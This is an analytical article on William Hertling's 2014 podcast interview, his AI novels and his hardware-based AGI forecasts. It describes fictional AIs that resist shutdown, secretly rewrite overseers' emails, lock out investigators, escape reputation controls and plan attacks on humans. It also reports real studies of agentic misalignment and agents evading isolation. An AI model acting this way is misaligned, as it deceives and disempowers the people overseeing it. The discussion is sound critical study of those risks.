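# William Hertling on Singularity 1 on 1: Avogadro Corp and emergent AI

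## The 2014 interview and the novels behind it

*William Hertling on Singularity 1 on 1* is a 45-minute interview about artificial intelligence that the podcaster Nikola Danaylov published on 7 March 2014. His guest, the American programmer and novelist William Hertling, had published three science fiction novels in which machines match and then surpass human intelligence. Danaylov took the episode's title, "The Singularity is closer than it appears!", from the subtitle of the first novel, *Avogadro Corp* (2011). They discussed how machines that intelligent might arise, how to predict when they would, and whether they would endanger people.

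Danaylov recorded the conversation in November 2013 at the novelist Greg Bear's house near Seattle, as one of three one-to-one interviews from that visit. *Science Fiction Author Ramez Naam* (Danaylov, 2014), an hour-long interview with Naam, who writes thrillers about connected minds, opened the series on 20 January 2014. Hertling's interview came next, followed by Singularity Weblog's *SciFi Master Greg Bear*. The three novelists also took part in a half-hour panel, which Danaylov released in October 2014 under his pen name, Socrates, as *Greg Bear, Ramez Naam and William Hertling on the Singularity* (Socrates, 2014).

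The podcast started in 2010, about four years before Hertling's interview, and is now called Singularity.FM. Its Play Podcasts directory entry, *Singularity.FM*, lists 332 episodes over 16 years, including 47 from 2013, the busiest year. Singularity.FM lists the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the novelist Vernor Vinge among its past guests.

According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *William Hertling, MSc, MBA*, Hertling earned two degrees in computer science, co-founded the software company Tripwire and ran its engineering, and later worked at Hewlett-Packard, where he obtained patents on networking protocols, printing and web applications. As a boy he had wired seven phone lines into an Apple IIe to build an online chat system. The novels draw on this engineering background, with machines that run short of servers and programmers who have deadlines.

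### What survives of the conversation

Danaylov posted the audio and video on his site without a transcript, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere. The written record of what he and Hertling discussed is one long sentence, ending in an ellipsis, in the episode notes, *William Hertling* (Danaylov, 2014). The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET, 2014) reposted the notes almost word for word the same day and added nothing about Hertling's answers.

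The list begins with two books that had influenced Hertling, Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, and how somebody challenged him to become a novelist. The next topic is whether one can predict technological progress by extending current trends in software and hardware. Danaylov then lists theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want and so predict what they will do, as important for creating artificial intelligence. The two then discussed whether the singularity was more likely to happen in a hacker's garage or a military lab.

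They also compared a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves itself far beyond human ability within minutes, days or weeks, with a soft takeoff, in which the change takes years or decades. They discussed whole-brain simulation and its falling cost. Such a simulation runs a model of a brain's neurons and connections on a computer. Danaylov asked whether an AI apocalypse was plausible. The last topics were transhumanism, the project of enhancing people through technology, and healthy life extension.

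The list names the topics but not Hertling's positions on them. The best evidence for those is his own writing from around the same time, along with 33rd Square's short report of the Seattle panel, *Greg Bear, Ramez Naam and William Hertling on the Singularity* (2014). On the garage and the military lab, for instance, he argued at the panel, according to the report, that cheaper hardware would let hobbyists do more and more AI work, and that their motives for what they built would differ from a company's. He may well have told Danaylov the same thing in the interview, but the notes do not show whether he did.

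### A lunchtime argument

*Avogadro Corp* began with an argument over lunch in 2010. Hertling told the story in text he wrote before publication for a Kickstarter campaign he never launched. He had been arguing that rising processor speeds made human-level artificial intelligence inevitable. His friend replied that people would have to do the programming, and that they were not clever enough to create something as intelligent as themselves, let alone more so. The friend then challenged him to describe a way an artificial intelligence could be born. Hertling described one by extrapolating from programming techniques he already knew, which gave him the idea for his book. According to Danaylov's notes, he outlined it on "the proverbial paper-napkin".

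The friend was right that faster processors don't help if nobody knows which program to write, but he assumed that a designer must understand an intelligence before it can exist. In Hertling's scenario, nobody has that understanding. His programmers set out to make ELOPe, a tool that rewrites emails to be more persuasive, and end up with something far more capable than anyone planned. If that can happen, a program can exceed the limits of the people who wrote it.

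The story answers the friend rather well, but it isn't enough to support Hertling's original claim that human-level AI is inevitable. A coherent story shows at most that such AI *could* arise in a certain way. This one also depends on its program going from editing emails to pursuing plans in the world, which is the step the friend doubted. Hertling stood by the stronger claim. 33rd Square reported that on the Seattle panel he called the singularity an inevitable outcome of technological progress and evolution, while Naam was much more sceptical.

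The first two books on Danaylov's list help explain that confidence. Kurzweil's is the best-known argument that computing trends lead to machine intelligence on a predictable schedule. Hertling discussed Stross's *Accelerando* in *The Value of Science Fiction in Understanding the Singularity* (2014), an essay that Danaylov's site published three days after the interview. He wrote that the novel changed how he thought about the whole field, and that afterward any science fiction novel that did not consider the singularity seemed implausible to him.

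In the same essay, Hertling defended fiction as a way of thinking about AI, an idea that people working on machine intelligence had scoffed at in front of him. He argued that stories reach people who would never open a technical book, train readers to accept a premise and explore its consequences, and prevent panic by making ideas familiar. He said he was "somewhat shocked" that some readers found *Avogadro Corp* far-fetched, since he had tried to keep it as close to reality as possible, and he attributed their reaction to inexperience with the genre. That explanation is a little too easy, because a reader who accepts spaceships may still doubt a particular step in a plot about software. Hertling also called storytelling the most effective mode of persuasion, which should worry anyone who wants to use a novel as evidence, because a gripping scenario can persuade readers even if its weakest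 step would fail in reality.

### Singularity, human-level AI, emergent AI

Hertling remarked in the essay that Danaylov's podcast had produced almost as many definitions of the singularity as it had guests. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* traces the word to a conversation in the 1950s in which the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of ever faster technological progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge noted that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge himself tied the word to the creation of superhuman intellect, and described a point "where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

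Kurzweil's version is more quantitative. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, and according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) the function here is the rate of progress. Kurzweil expects people to merge with the intelligence they have created and multiply their own a billionfold by 2045. He therefore gives the singularity a date and describes how people will emerge from it, whereas Vinge treats it as the limit of what people can foresee. Bear offered the Seattle panel an even looser definition. According to 33rd Square's report, he considered the singularity in a way already here, because so many people neither understand nor control their world. This definition doesn't require intelligent machines, and it is hard to see what could count against it, though it may be a fair complaint about modern life.

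The singularity in Hertling's novels is closest to Vinge's version, a point at which machine intelligence changes the world so much that people can no longer foresee or steer what follows. Human-level AI is a more modest idea, a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Hertling also calls it "strong AI" or "AGI", for artificial general intelligence. Emergent AI is AI whose general abilities or aims arise from a system built for something narrower, without anyone planning them.

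Human-level AI can arrive without a singularity, and in the novels it does, as far as the public can tell. ELOPe, an emergent AI, reaches human level in the first book. Ten years later, at the start of the second, its existence is still a closely guarded secret and most people's lives go on much as before.

### A virus that evolves

*A.I. Apocalypse* (2012) gives a second route to emergence. It answers the lunchtime objection more radically than the first, because nobody even builds a useful tool. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2015), the book log of the programmer John Walker, describes the mechanism. Leon Tsarev is a high school student who wants to study biology. His uncle in Russia works for organised criminals, writing software that hijacks other people's computers and runs them as a network called a "botnet". The software has stopped working well, and the criminals, who are threatening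 murder, force Leon to write a replacement. He knows little about computer viruses, so he borrows from biological ones.

His program, Phage, changes as it copies itself. It can also absorb useful algorithms from the systems it infects, much as bacteria pick up genes from one another. Variants that defend themselves better and spread faster crowd out the rest. The uncle releases Phage on the five thousand computers left in his botnet, and by the time Leon has slept off his exhaustion, it has taken over most of the world's connected devices. Phones, vehicles, electronic locks and utilities stop working. New York starts to burn because the fire engines cannot move. Phage keeps evolving. Separate pieces do better when they combine, and the software counterpart of multicellular life appears. Eventually Phage becomes conscious and starts to explore its surroundings.

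According to a 2012 review for the Libertarian Futurist Society, the young heroes believe they are fighting one rogue AI, but many have woken up and worked out a system of trade and barter among themselves. Later the AIs trade with humans too. People can bargain more easily with many programs that already trade than with a single program that has a single aim. Phage does its worst damage before any of this, when it has no intentions, by using up the machines people depend on.

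The doubtful step is the virus developing a mind. Selection favors whatever copies itself successfully, and a virus can do that without understanding anything. Hertling needs competition among variants to become so fierce that modelling the world gives them an advantage. Biological evolution did get from cells to minds, so the step is not absurd, but it took billions of years. The novel compresses them into a very short time because computers run so fast. Fourmilab counts this speed among the things the book gets right and other singularity stories miss, though a more skeptical reader could call it the largest assumption in the plot.

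Besides accident and evolution, Hertling considered a deliberate route to AI through teaching. In his 2014 essay, where he recommended Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, he suspected that much early strong AI would grow and learn somewhat as people do, and that start-up companies would specialise in training and educating it. None of the plots of his first three novels depends on this idea.

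### An AI that slips its licence

*The Last Firewall* (2013) moves past the origins of AI to 2035, when AIs are everywhere and the strongest, Class IV, are a thousand times more intelligent than humans. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2016) describes how the peace is kept. Leon Tsarev and Mike Williams, one of ELOPe's creators, run an Institute for Applied Ethics, which licenses every AI and imposes incentives to respect human values. The AIs also rate one another's conduct, and a bad reputation hurts them. Half of the human population has no job, but a guaranteed income has abolished poverty. Most people accept this arrangement, but an anti-AI party is growing. Then a string of unexplained murders begins, and an enforcement team that the Institute sends to investigate goes silent.

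The AI behind this has escaped the reputation system by cutting itself off from the global network, as Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2018) explains in its review of the sequel. This is perhaps the easiest danger in the series to turn into an argument. Reputation restrains only an AI whose behaviour others can observe, so the incentives stop working on the one that most needs them. The novel's solution is less useful as a safety plan, because the humans end up relying on Catherine Matthews, a nineteen-year-old with a neural implant and unusual powers over the network.

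Walker had a different worry about the Institute. He wrote in Fourmilab that keeping intelligent beings subordinate and forbidding them to act on their own priorities is slavery. The charge depends on the AIs having interests of their own, and it holds within the novels because Hertling's AIs plainly do.

He took the argument further in *The Turing Exception* (2015), the last book of the series. When it came out, Danaylov (2015) interviewed him again for 70 minutes in *William Hertling*. In the novel, the United States has responded to the events of 2035 by banning all but weak and obedient AIs, and after a disaster in Miami a worldwide limit cripples the rest. A hidden group of AIs called XOR repeatedly simulates whether they are more likely to survive by moving against humanity or by waiting. They attack when moving against humanity gives them the better chance. Each new restriction makes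 waiting look worse, so rules meant to protect people bring the attack closer. In his 2014 essay, Hertling had already praised Warwick Collins's novel *Computer One* for its "compelling argument" that an AI would probably try to wipe out humans pre-emptively.

The second interview covers ways to make AI less dangerous, including a kill switch for the Internet, and whether AI or humanity poses the greater risk. A kill switch would be more useful against Phage, which needs the network to spread, than against the AI in *The Last Firewall*, whose first move was to disconnect.

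## How an email-writing program could escape its makers' control

In *Avogadro Corp*, David Ryan leads a software project at the world's leading internet company, a thinly disguised Google. His job is "to test an unproven concept", according to a passage from the novel quoted in Warwick's *A cautionary tale about artificial intelligence*. The concept is ELOPe (Email Language Optimization Project), a tool for writing persuasive emails.

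ELOPe draws on all the email service's traffic, so it can look up how a particular recipient has responded to other people and suggest wording to suit them. According to John Walker's review on Fourmilab, the altered messages in the pilot test were much more persuasive, even to project members who knew that software had changed what they were reading.

Hertling laid out what happens next in his unused Kickstarter text. ELOPe needs thousands of times more servers than any other project, and David hides this from the executives when he presents his results. They are impressed, but the vice-president of operations threatens to remove ELOPe from the servers unless David and his chief architect, Mike Williams, cut its consumption within two weeks. A few days before the deadline, they know they can't, so David gives the program a hidden directive to maximise the project's success. From then on,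 ELOPe filters the company's email and secretly alters any message that mentions ELOPe.

At first this works very well. Five thousand servers arrive from other divisions, along with experts to help optimise the code. Other altered emails persuade people to develop new capabilities for the program. Then people who look too closely are locked out of their accounts, and Mike goes to Wisconsin on a pointless errand just when David needs him. David tries to remove his code but no longer can. Gene Keyes, an old auditor who trusts only paper, finds financial oddities that all point to the same conclusion. The three men try to shut ELOPe down, but it anticipates and blocks every move. Meanwhile, Mike notices in the news that the program is also fostering peace agreements and stabilising financial markets, and he has to consider whether they should stop it at all.

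As an argument about real software, the story rests on four claims:

1. Choosing words for their effect can move people to act.
2. An open-ended goal makes it useful for a program to gain resources and stay switched on.
3. The program works through the same channel that its overseers rely on.
4. People who have something to hide delay the discovery.

### Can better wording move people to act?

In a blog post on the technology of his first two novels, Hertling labelled the floating data centres "Research" and the wave-power machines "Real", but ELOPe's optimisation of email language "Made Up". He quoted an analysis by Jacob Perkins, chief technology officer of Weotta, who split the task into identifying an email's topic, learning which wording gets the desired outcome, and generating new text. Perkins thought that software could manage the topics and the text, but that learning which wording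 works was much harder because it would take massive amounts of hand-verified training data.

Because people also differ in what persuades them, Perkins expected ELOPe to need a separate language model for each cluster of similar readers on each topic. A thousand topics averaging fifty clusters each would need 50,000 models. This gave Hertling a technical reason for the server shortage that drives his plot.

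When Gmail began to suggest replies, Hertling wrote in *Google announces ELOPe* (2015) that the feature was not exactly ELOPe but was getting closer. Gmail offered a choice of short replies that the user was likely to send. ELOPe's goal is much more ambitious because it chooses wording based on what the recipient will do.

General-purpose language models have since become very persuasive without Perkins's thousands of specialised models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The AI moved them about 13 points further than a neutral chat did, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had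 chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

However, much of the AI's advantage came from writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters whom they had coached in the meantime. ELOPe would face a similar limit, since it edits messages that have to pass as a colleague's own. But software that argued as well as a coached champion debater in every email about a project would still be a strong influence in the project's favor.

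ELOPe needs people to hand over servers, not just change their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested actions directly with 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to persuade them to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Of the approaches tested, giving people information about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least. A mixture of techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

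The effects on action were also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This fits the novel, where the executives like ELOPe from the start. The program has to persuade them to provide servers, but it has few real opponents to convert, although the vice-president of operations is a harder case.

The comparison needs some caution, partly because signing a petition involves almost no effort or risk, whereas a manager who gives away servers has to explain the loss. The researchers also paid their participants to talk to the AI, and they suspect that getting people's attention is the main obstacle outside a study. That obstacle mostly disappears inside a company, because employees have to read email from their managers.

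Tone alone seems to do much less. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) varied whether a chatbot sounded optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational when it asked for donations. It reports that pessimism affected how much people gave, but only slightly. To get its five thousand servers, ELOPe would probably have to change the content of people's emails, not just their tone.

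### Knowing what the reader believes

Theory of mind, which Danaylov lists among the interview's topics, matters more later in the plot. A program could learn from past emails that a manager approves requests that mention customers, and use that pattern without representing the manager's beliefs. Similarly, in the experiments with debaters, the AI's advantage came largely from supplying more information, which takes no special insight into the reader.

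Deceiving a whole office is harder. In an example from Hertling's post on the technology, a manager is about to go on vacation. ELOPe emails a colleague in the manager's name, explaining a decision and asking the colleague to handle any questions. Everyone else receives an announcement that refers them to this colleague. The colleague believes the manager made the decision, the others believe the colleague, and the manager is not there to correct them. To plan this, a program has to keep track of who believes what, who will ask whom, and when the manager will be back.

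Psychologists test for this ability with stories about false beliefs. Someone puts an object in a drawer and leaves, another person moves it, and a child has to say where the first person will look. A language model that answers "in the drawer" may be tracking the character's belief or repeating a pattern from the many similar stories in its training text. Changing the details of the story helps to show which, but even a model that passes has only answered a question about a character, while ELOPe has to predict real colleagues who can change their minds, talk to each other and make phone calls.

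So although ELOPe could have had its early success with the servers without theory of mind, it needs that ability to block its makers' every move, and the novel assumes it has a great deal of it by then.

### Why a project goal leads to self-protection

Computing power and staying switched on are the standard examples of instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help with almost any other aim. The connection is unusually direct in ELOPe's case, since David writes the directive because the project needs servers, and a project that the company cancels has not succeeded.

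The program doesn't need a will to live to protect itself, because avoiding shutdown makes it more likely to achieve its goal. If q is the chance that someone shuts it down and s is the chance that it succeeds if it keeps running, its overall chance of success is (1 − q) × s. When s is 0.9, cutting the risk of a shutdown from 30% to 10% raises the chance of success from 63% to 81%. Lowering q helps whatever the goal is, as long as s is above zero. Self-protection would stop being worthwhile only if the goal also counted the resulting harm, and David's directive includes nothing about honesty, the needs of other divisions or Mike's time.

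A narrower instruction would have been safer. If David had told ELOPe to obtain 500 servers by Friday and then stop, the program would have had little use for another 4,500. Some risk would remain, because a program that can never be certain it has met its target may keep taking precautions. But "maximise" was an especially bad choice of word because it sets no point at which the program has done enough.

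The arithmetic also works only if the program can represent its own shutdown and compare plans for avoiding it. David's change doesn't obviously give it these abilities. A filter that scores each email by the reply it is likely to get can be extremely effective without planning ahead. In the novel, people receive altered emails with requests to extend the program, and their additions narrow this gap. According to the Libertarian Futurist Society review, these additions include applications that connect other software to ELOPe by email. They explain ELOPe's growing reach, but the step from improving messages to planning a campaign remains the least supported part of the scenario.

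One could also question whether ELOPe is an emergent AI, since a person wrote its goal. The review calls its origin accidental, which is right in the sense that David didn't intend to create it. But he typed in the goal himself, and it poorly specified what he wanted, which was to save his project without upending the company. Only ELOPe's ability to pursue that goal by means he never considered is emergent.

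A colleague who reviewed David's code before it went live could have spotted the directive and objected, but couldn't have predicted from it that the program would one day send Mike to Wisconsin. Finding that out would have required testing what the program could do while giving it access to much less than the entire company's email.

A program that cuts off people's accounts is equally troublesome whether or not it is conscious. Walker asked in Fourmilab whether ELOPe had become conscious and answered "Who knows?", comparing it with Watson, the IBM system that won at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without anybody supposing that it was aware of winning.

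### Control by email

ELOPe's position in the company matters at least as much as its intelligence. Managers use email to approve spending, report problems and agree on responses. A program that can rewrite those messages can alter the request, the approval and the later complaint, and each will look as if it came from a trusted colleague. The AI had no such advantage in any of the persuasion experiments, where participants were talking to a stranger.

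This scenario is more realistic at some companies than at others. Hertling based it on his own job from 2003 onward, in which everyone he dealt with worked somewhere else. He exchanged emails with them daily, spoke to them by phone once a week and often learned of decisions by email. Google employees who read the novel told him their company was very different, because they worked in one place and settled much more face to face. In an office like that, people might quickly discover that ELOPe had forged a decision.

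A program that can only send email can still fill in forms and place orders through a bridge that lets people use websites by email. Hertling had read an IBM paper about such a bridge, and he later found working services of the same kind, one of them apparently running since 1998.

The ease with which ELOPe gets weapons is harder to accept. It has requests sent to arm an offshore data centre with remote-controlled weapons, and the Libertarian Futurist Society review describes it as seemingly willing to kill in what it perceives as self-defence. In his post, Hertling cites real armed robots, such as the tank-like Foster-Miller Talon, and mentions that piracy is a problem for data centres at sea, which would give ELOPe a pretext for the request. But an internet company couldn't necessarily order such a robot by email. The seller, the lawyers and the installation crew would all have questions,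 and at least some of them would phone. The argument doesn't depend on the weapons, though, because ELOPe mostly hinders its opponents by locking their accounts and sending them on pointless errands.

A sensible precaution is to keep records that the program cannot edit and have somebody check them regularly. In the novel, Gene Keyes keeps his on paper. ELOPe can change a message about a purchase, but it can't change a printout in his office, so he can compare the two. Keyes is the only person making this check, an unpopular auditor working alone in an empty building over the company's two-week holiday shutdown.

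### What David has to hide

The first deception in the story is David's. He conceals the server use before ELOPe has altered any emails, and then conceals the directive. When strange things start to happen, he is the person best placed to explain them, but he would have to confess to both. The program doesn't need to hide its origin as long as David keeps it secret.

His colleagues have a more innocent reason not to investigate. In Hertling's summary of *Avogadro Corp*, the team is initially thrilled to receive extra servers and programmers. This may be the most realistic part of the book, because people are much less likely to question unexplained extra resources than an unexplained cut.

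Concealment only gives the program time, however. If David had been honest, he could have warned everyone within a day, while ELOPe still had few servers and no new capabilities. A month later, he would have had to send the same warning through email that ELOPe was already editing. The risk therefore depends on how quickly the program gains servers and capabilities while people keep quiet, and in the novel this happens very quickly.

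### Agents in simulated companies

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested language models in a situation much like ELOPe's. According to DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a law firm's account of the study, researchers placed 16 leading models in fictional companies. They gave the models harmless business goals, access to sensitive but invented information, and the ability to send emails without a person's approval. Some goals were vague, such as "serve American interests". The researchers then examined what happened when a company's change of direction conflicted with the model's goal.

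All 16 models showed some form of agentic misalignment, in which an AI acts against the organisation that deployed it. This is good evidence for the claim about open-ended goals, because the behaviour appeared across models and without a directive as reckless as David's.

It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in an ordinary office. The researchers built the conflict on purpose, and some of their scenarios left the model no ethical option, whereas real work usually offers one. A model may also treat a contrived scenario as fiction. Because the employees were fictional, the study couldn't test whether the emails would have fooled anyone. The persuasion experiments had real participants, but the AI was following the researchers' instructions and had nothing of its own to protect. The studies support two parts of Hertling's scenario separately, but none of them shows a program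 turning against its company and then persuading real staff to help it.

Agents have also evaded their restrictions outside such scripted scenarios. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, investigated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face and found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board.

### Should they stop a program that brokers peace?

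There are good reasons to leave ELOPe alone. If the peace agreements are real, they are keeping people alive, and trying to shut the program down could end the agreements and provoke it to defend itself. David, Mike and Gene would be taking that risk on behalf of everyone else.

But the good deeds are weak evidence of good intentions. Wars and financial crashes threaten data centres and the company that pays for them, so a program that cared only about the project's success would have reason to prevent both. As long as peace helped the project, such a program would behave as well as a benevolent one, so Mike can't tell from news reports which kind ELOPe is. He would learn more from a case in which ELOPe had to give something up to help people, but he has little opportunity in the novel to arrange one.

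Fourmilab describes ELOPe in the sequel as a largely benign influence, with its own data centres and a separate company, headed by Mike, that runs it. Avogadro's chief executive has become president of the United States, "doubtless with the help of ELOPe". Because ELOPe was still a secret, voters could not take its role in the election into account.

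## Forecasting human-level AI from the growth of computing power

ELOPe is almost shut down for lack of servers. Hertling believed that a shortage of computing power was also holding back real AI, and that he could estimate when the shortage would end. He explained his method in *How To Predict The Future*, an essay from about 2012. Since the mid-1990s, he had kept a spreadsheet of the processing power, disk capacity, memory and modem speed of the computers he had owned, and had calculated how much each improved per year.

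To forecast when an invention will arrive, Hertling measures the yearly growth of a hardware trend and projects it forward. He then works out what level the invention needs and finds the year when the trend reaches it.

### A date for streaming video

As graduate students at the University of Arizona, Hertling and his friend Gene Kim studied how to send video over networks. Researchers kept improving compression, and every year people said that next year would be the year for video. Hertling stopped trying to predict compression breakthroughs and asked how fast a connection would have to be to carry video.

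He assumed 320 by 200 pixel video at 16 frames per second, with one byte per pixel. That comes to 1,024,000 bytes, or about 8.2 megabits, per second. Fivefold compression would reduce it to about 1.6 megabits per second, a speed his modem trend reached in 2005. Kim laughed at the forecast, but YouTube arrived in February of that year.

The spreadsheet also pointed to a music downloading service in 1999 or 2000, and Napster appeared in June 1999. Hertling used just two of his modems, bought in 1986 and 1998, to project a 25-megabit connection for 2012, when he actually had 30 megabits.

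These are good results, though Hertling chose which ones to report, and the arrival of streaming video is vague enough to fit several dates, since people were already watching small, jerky clips online in the 1990s. Video is also unusually easy to forecast because the number of bits in a picture can be calculated, whereas nobody knows how to make the equivalent calculation for a mind.

### From processors to minds

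To estimate the growth of processing power, Hertling compared an Intel chip from 1996, which ran 541 million instructions per second (MIPS), with one from 2011, which ran 177,730 MIPS. That is a 328.5-fold increase in 15 years, or growth by a factor of 1.47 a year. At that rate, a personal computer would reach about 40 million MIPS in 2025 and 620 billion MIPS in 2050.

With growth this fast, even a huge underestimate of the brain's complexity delays the date surprisingly little. If a brain turns out to be 1,000 times more complex than expected, the extra wait is the number of years n for which 1.47ⁿ = 1,000, so n = log 1,000 ÷ log 1.47, or about 18 years. If it is a million times more complex, the extra wait is about 36 years.

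Hertling forecast human-level AI between 2024 and 2050, and later moved the start to 2025. The year depends on the estimate of the brain's complexity and the number of computers available. The original range spans 26 years, during which computing power would grow more than 20,000-fold, so he left a lot of room for error. The early date assumes a cluster of over 1,000 computers. On the same trend, a single home computer would match that cluster 18 years later, in the early 2040s.

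All this only estimates when the hardware will be powerful enough. Hertling also had to assume that somebody would write the software soon after machines could run it, and that no program could be much more efficient than a brain. He defended the second assumption in a footnote, saying he would "bet on millions of years of evolution".

### The falling cost of simulating a brain

Whole-brain simulation offers a way around both the software problem and the objection that people aren't clever enough to design a mind, because programmers would copy one that already works. Its cost should also fall as hardware gets cheaper. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) gives the example of an AI that needs 10,000 computers at first, 100 after ten years and only one after twenty. He assumes that computing power doubles every 18 months. At the growth rate in his own spreadsheet,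 1.47 times a year, reaching one computer would take about 24 years.

He was replying to *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, in which his fellow novelist Naam made a similar calculation for brains. An IBM supercomputer with 147,456 processors had simulated 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses, roughly the size of a cat's brain, at one six-hundredth of real speed. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and well over 100 trillion synapses. Naam assumed that computers get 100 times faster every decade and concluded that a supercomputer able to run a human brain at full speed should be on sale by roughly 2035 to 2040.

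His numbers are fairly consistent. Going by synapses, the IBM machine would have to be about 6,700 times faster, which would take 19 years at Naam's rate. Going by neurons, it would have to be 37,500 times faster, which would take 23 years. Counting from the early 2010s, that gives a date in the first half of the 2030s, so Naam's forecast allows some extra time.

But Naam's estimate was only for when a powerful enough computer would exist. Simulating a person would also require a map of the brain's wiring. The best non-invasive scanners could not resolve anything smaller than a clump of about 10,000 neurons, and the machines that could trace single connections did it by cutting the brain into slices 30 nanometres thick. The IBM model also left out the receptors that drugs act on and the glial cells that help with cognition. Naam thought these details might not matter, but that nobody would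 know until they tried. Hertling overstated his agreement with Naam when he wrote that "even Ramez" expected uploads approximating human intelligence to be feasible around 2040.

A cruder comparison came up when Hertling discussed AI at the South by Southwest (SXSW) festival in March 2012. A listener commenting on *Podcast from The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Hertling, 2012) quoted a rule from the discussion: cats have a tenth of our brain capacity, so once a lifelike robot cat walks down the street, human-level AI is about seven years away. At Hertling's growth rate, the wait would be six years. By Naam's neuron counts, a cat has only about a sixtieth of a human's brain capacity, which makes the wait eleven years. The bigger problem is that the rule works only if whoever built the cat would also know how to build human-level AI.

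### Is hardware really the bottleneck?

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a brain-based forecast long before Hertling. In 1988, he estimated that a brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second and projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. Human-level AI did not arrive when they reached it, which happened in 2008 according to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue with an imaginary Moravec.

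Yudkowsky argued that the date of human-level AI depends on the computing power available, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much computing power a mind takes at that level of knowledge. Forecasters who rely on the first because it is the only one with a graph are like someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He also pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to help, and he thought they use computation too differently as well.

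This criticism applies directly to Hertling's third step. If people need less hardware as they learn more, his trend has no fixed threshold to cross. Yudkowsky also rejected the idea behind the bet on evolution. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do enormous numbers of things at once, whereas a chip can perform a billion steps one after another. Some tasks that require a huge amount of neural activity should therefore take a chip little computation.

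Naam had complained that nobody knew how to build a sentient AI, and Hertling partly conceded the point in his reply. He compared the field to aviation before the Wright brothers, when people had studied gliders for nearly a century but still lacked an engine. The analogy is reasonable, but if AI also depends on an invention nobody has thought of yet, we can't predict its date from the growth of computing power.

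Several people defended hardware forecasts in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Carl Shulman argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few, so forecasters should give hardware the most attention. Paul Christiano thought Yudkowsky had misread Moravec, who had expected the necessary computing power in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 but in a $1,000 personal computer only by 2030. In *Rise of the Robots*, published in Scientific American, Moravec gave 2040 as the date for a robot with human intellectual abilities.

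Christiano also had evidence from chess. Modern software could win the 1995 computer chess championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing the actual winner used, while modern hardware would cut the cost of winning far more than 1,000-fold. Hardware therefore looks much more important for matching the 1995 level of play, but software looks more important for matching the 2015 level, because the old programs basically can't reach it on any hardware.

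Later evidence is similarly mixed. In *AI in 2030*, the research group Epoch AI calls computing power "the key to AI progress", while treating algorithms and data as important too. But the cost of a given level of performance has fallen much faster than hardware alone would explain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of solving problems from two mathematics benchmarks fell 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year, while Hertling's processors improved 1.47-fold a year. Competition between sellers probably accounts for some of the difference, but much of it has to come from better models and software, which his method deliberately leaves out.

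Hardware limits explain why nobody built human-level AI in 1990 much better than hardware trends predict when somebody will. Forecasters who base their estimates on the brain can at least show this uncertainty by spreading their probabilities over many years. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra did this, giving transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky rejected her method as well, and expected AI sooner.

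### Do trends outlast their limits?

Hertling had heard since the mid-1980s that chips were about to hit a fundamental limit. Manufacturers kept making them smaller anyway, and when clock speeds stalled, they added more processing cores. He accepted that some limits are real. Settlers could not claim new land forever, and the 1890s trend in horse manure would have buried New York if cars had not replaced horses.

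A trend can also slow down without stopping. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) uses essentially Hertling's formula, but with ranges instead of single numbers. It estimates when hardware as powerful as a brain will cost no more than a human worker, which AI Impacts takes to mean about $2.6 million for a machine that lasts three years. The simple calculation gives a range from 2003 to 2058. AI Impacts concluded there was a 30% chance that such hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later.

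AI Impacts found that computing had recently been getting ten times cheaper only every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the longer run. Hertling's rate implies a tenfold gain every six years. The table starts from his 2011 processor and shows when a computer would reach various multiples of its power. It treats falling prices as rising speeds, which is roughly right for someone who spends the same amount on each new computer.

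| Power needed, compared with the 2011 processor | Growth of 1.47 times a year | Tenfold every 10 years | Tenfold every 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2023 | 2031 | 2043 |
| 10,000 times | 2035 | 2051 | 2075 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2047 | 2071 | 2107 |

At the slower rates, a 1,000-fold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the predicted date by 30 to 48 years instead of 18, so the forecast is robust to large errors only if growth stays fast.

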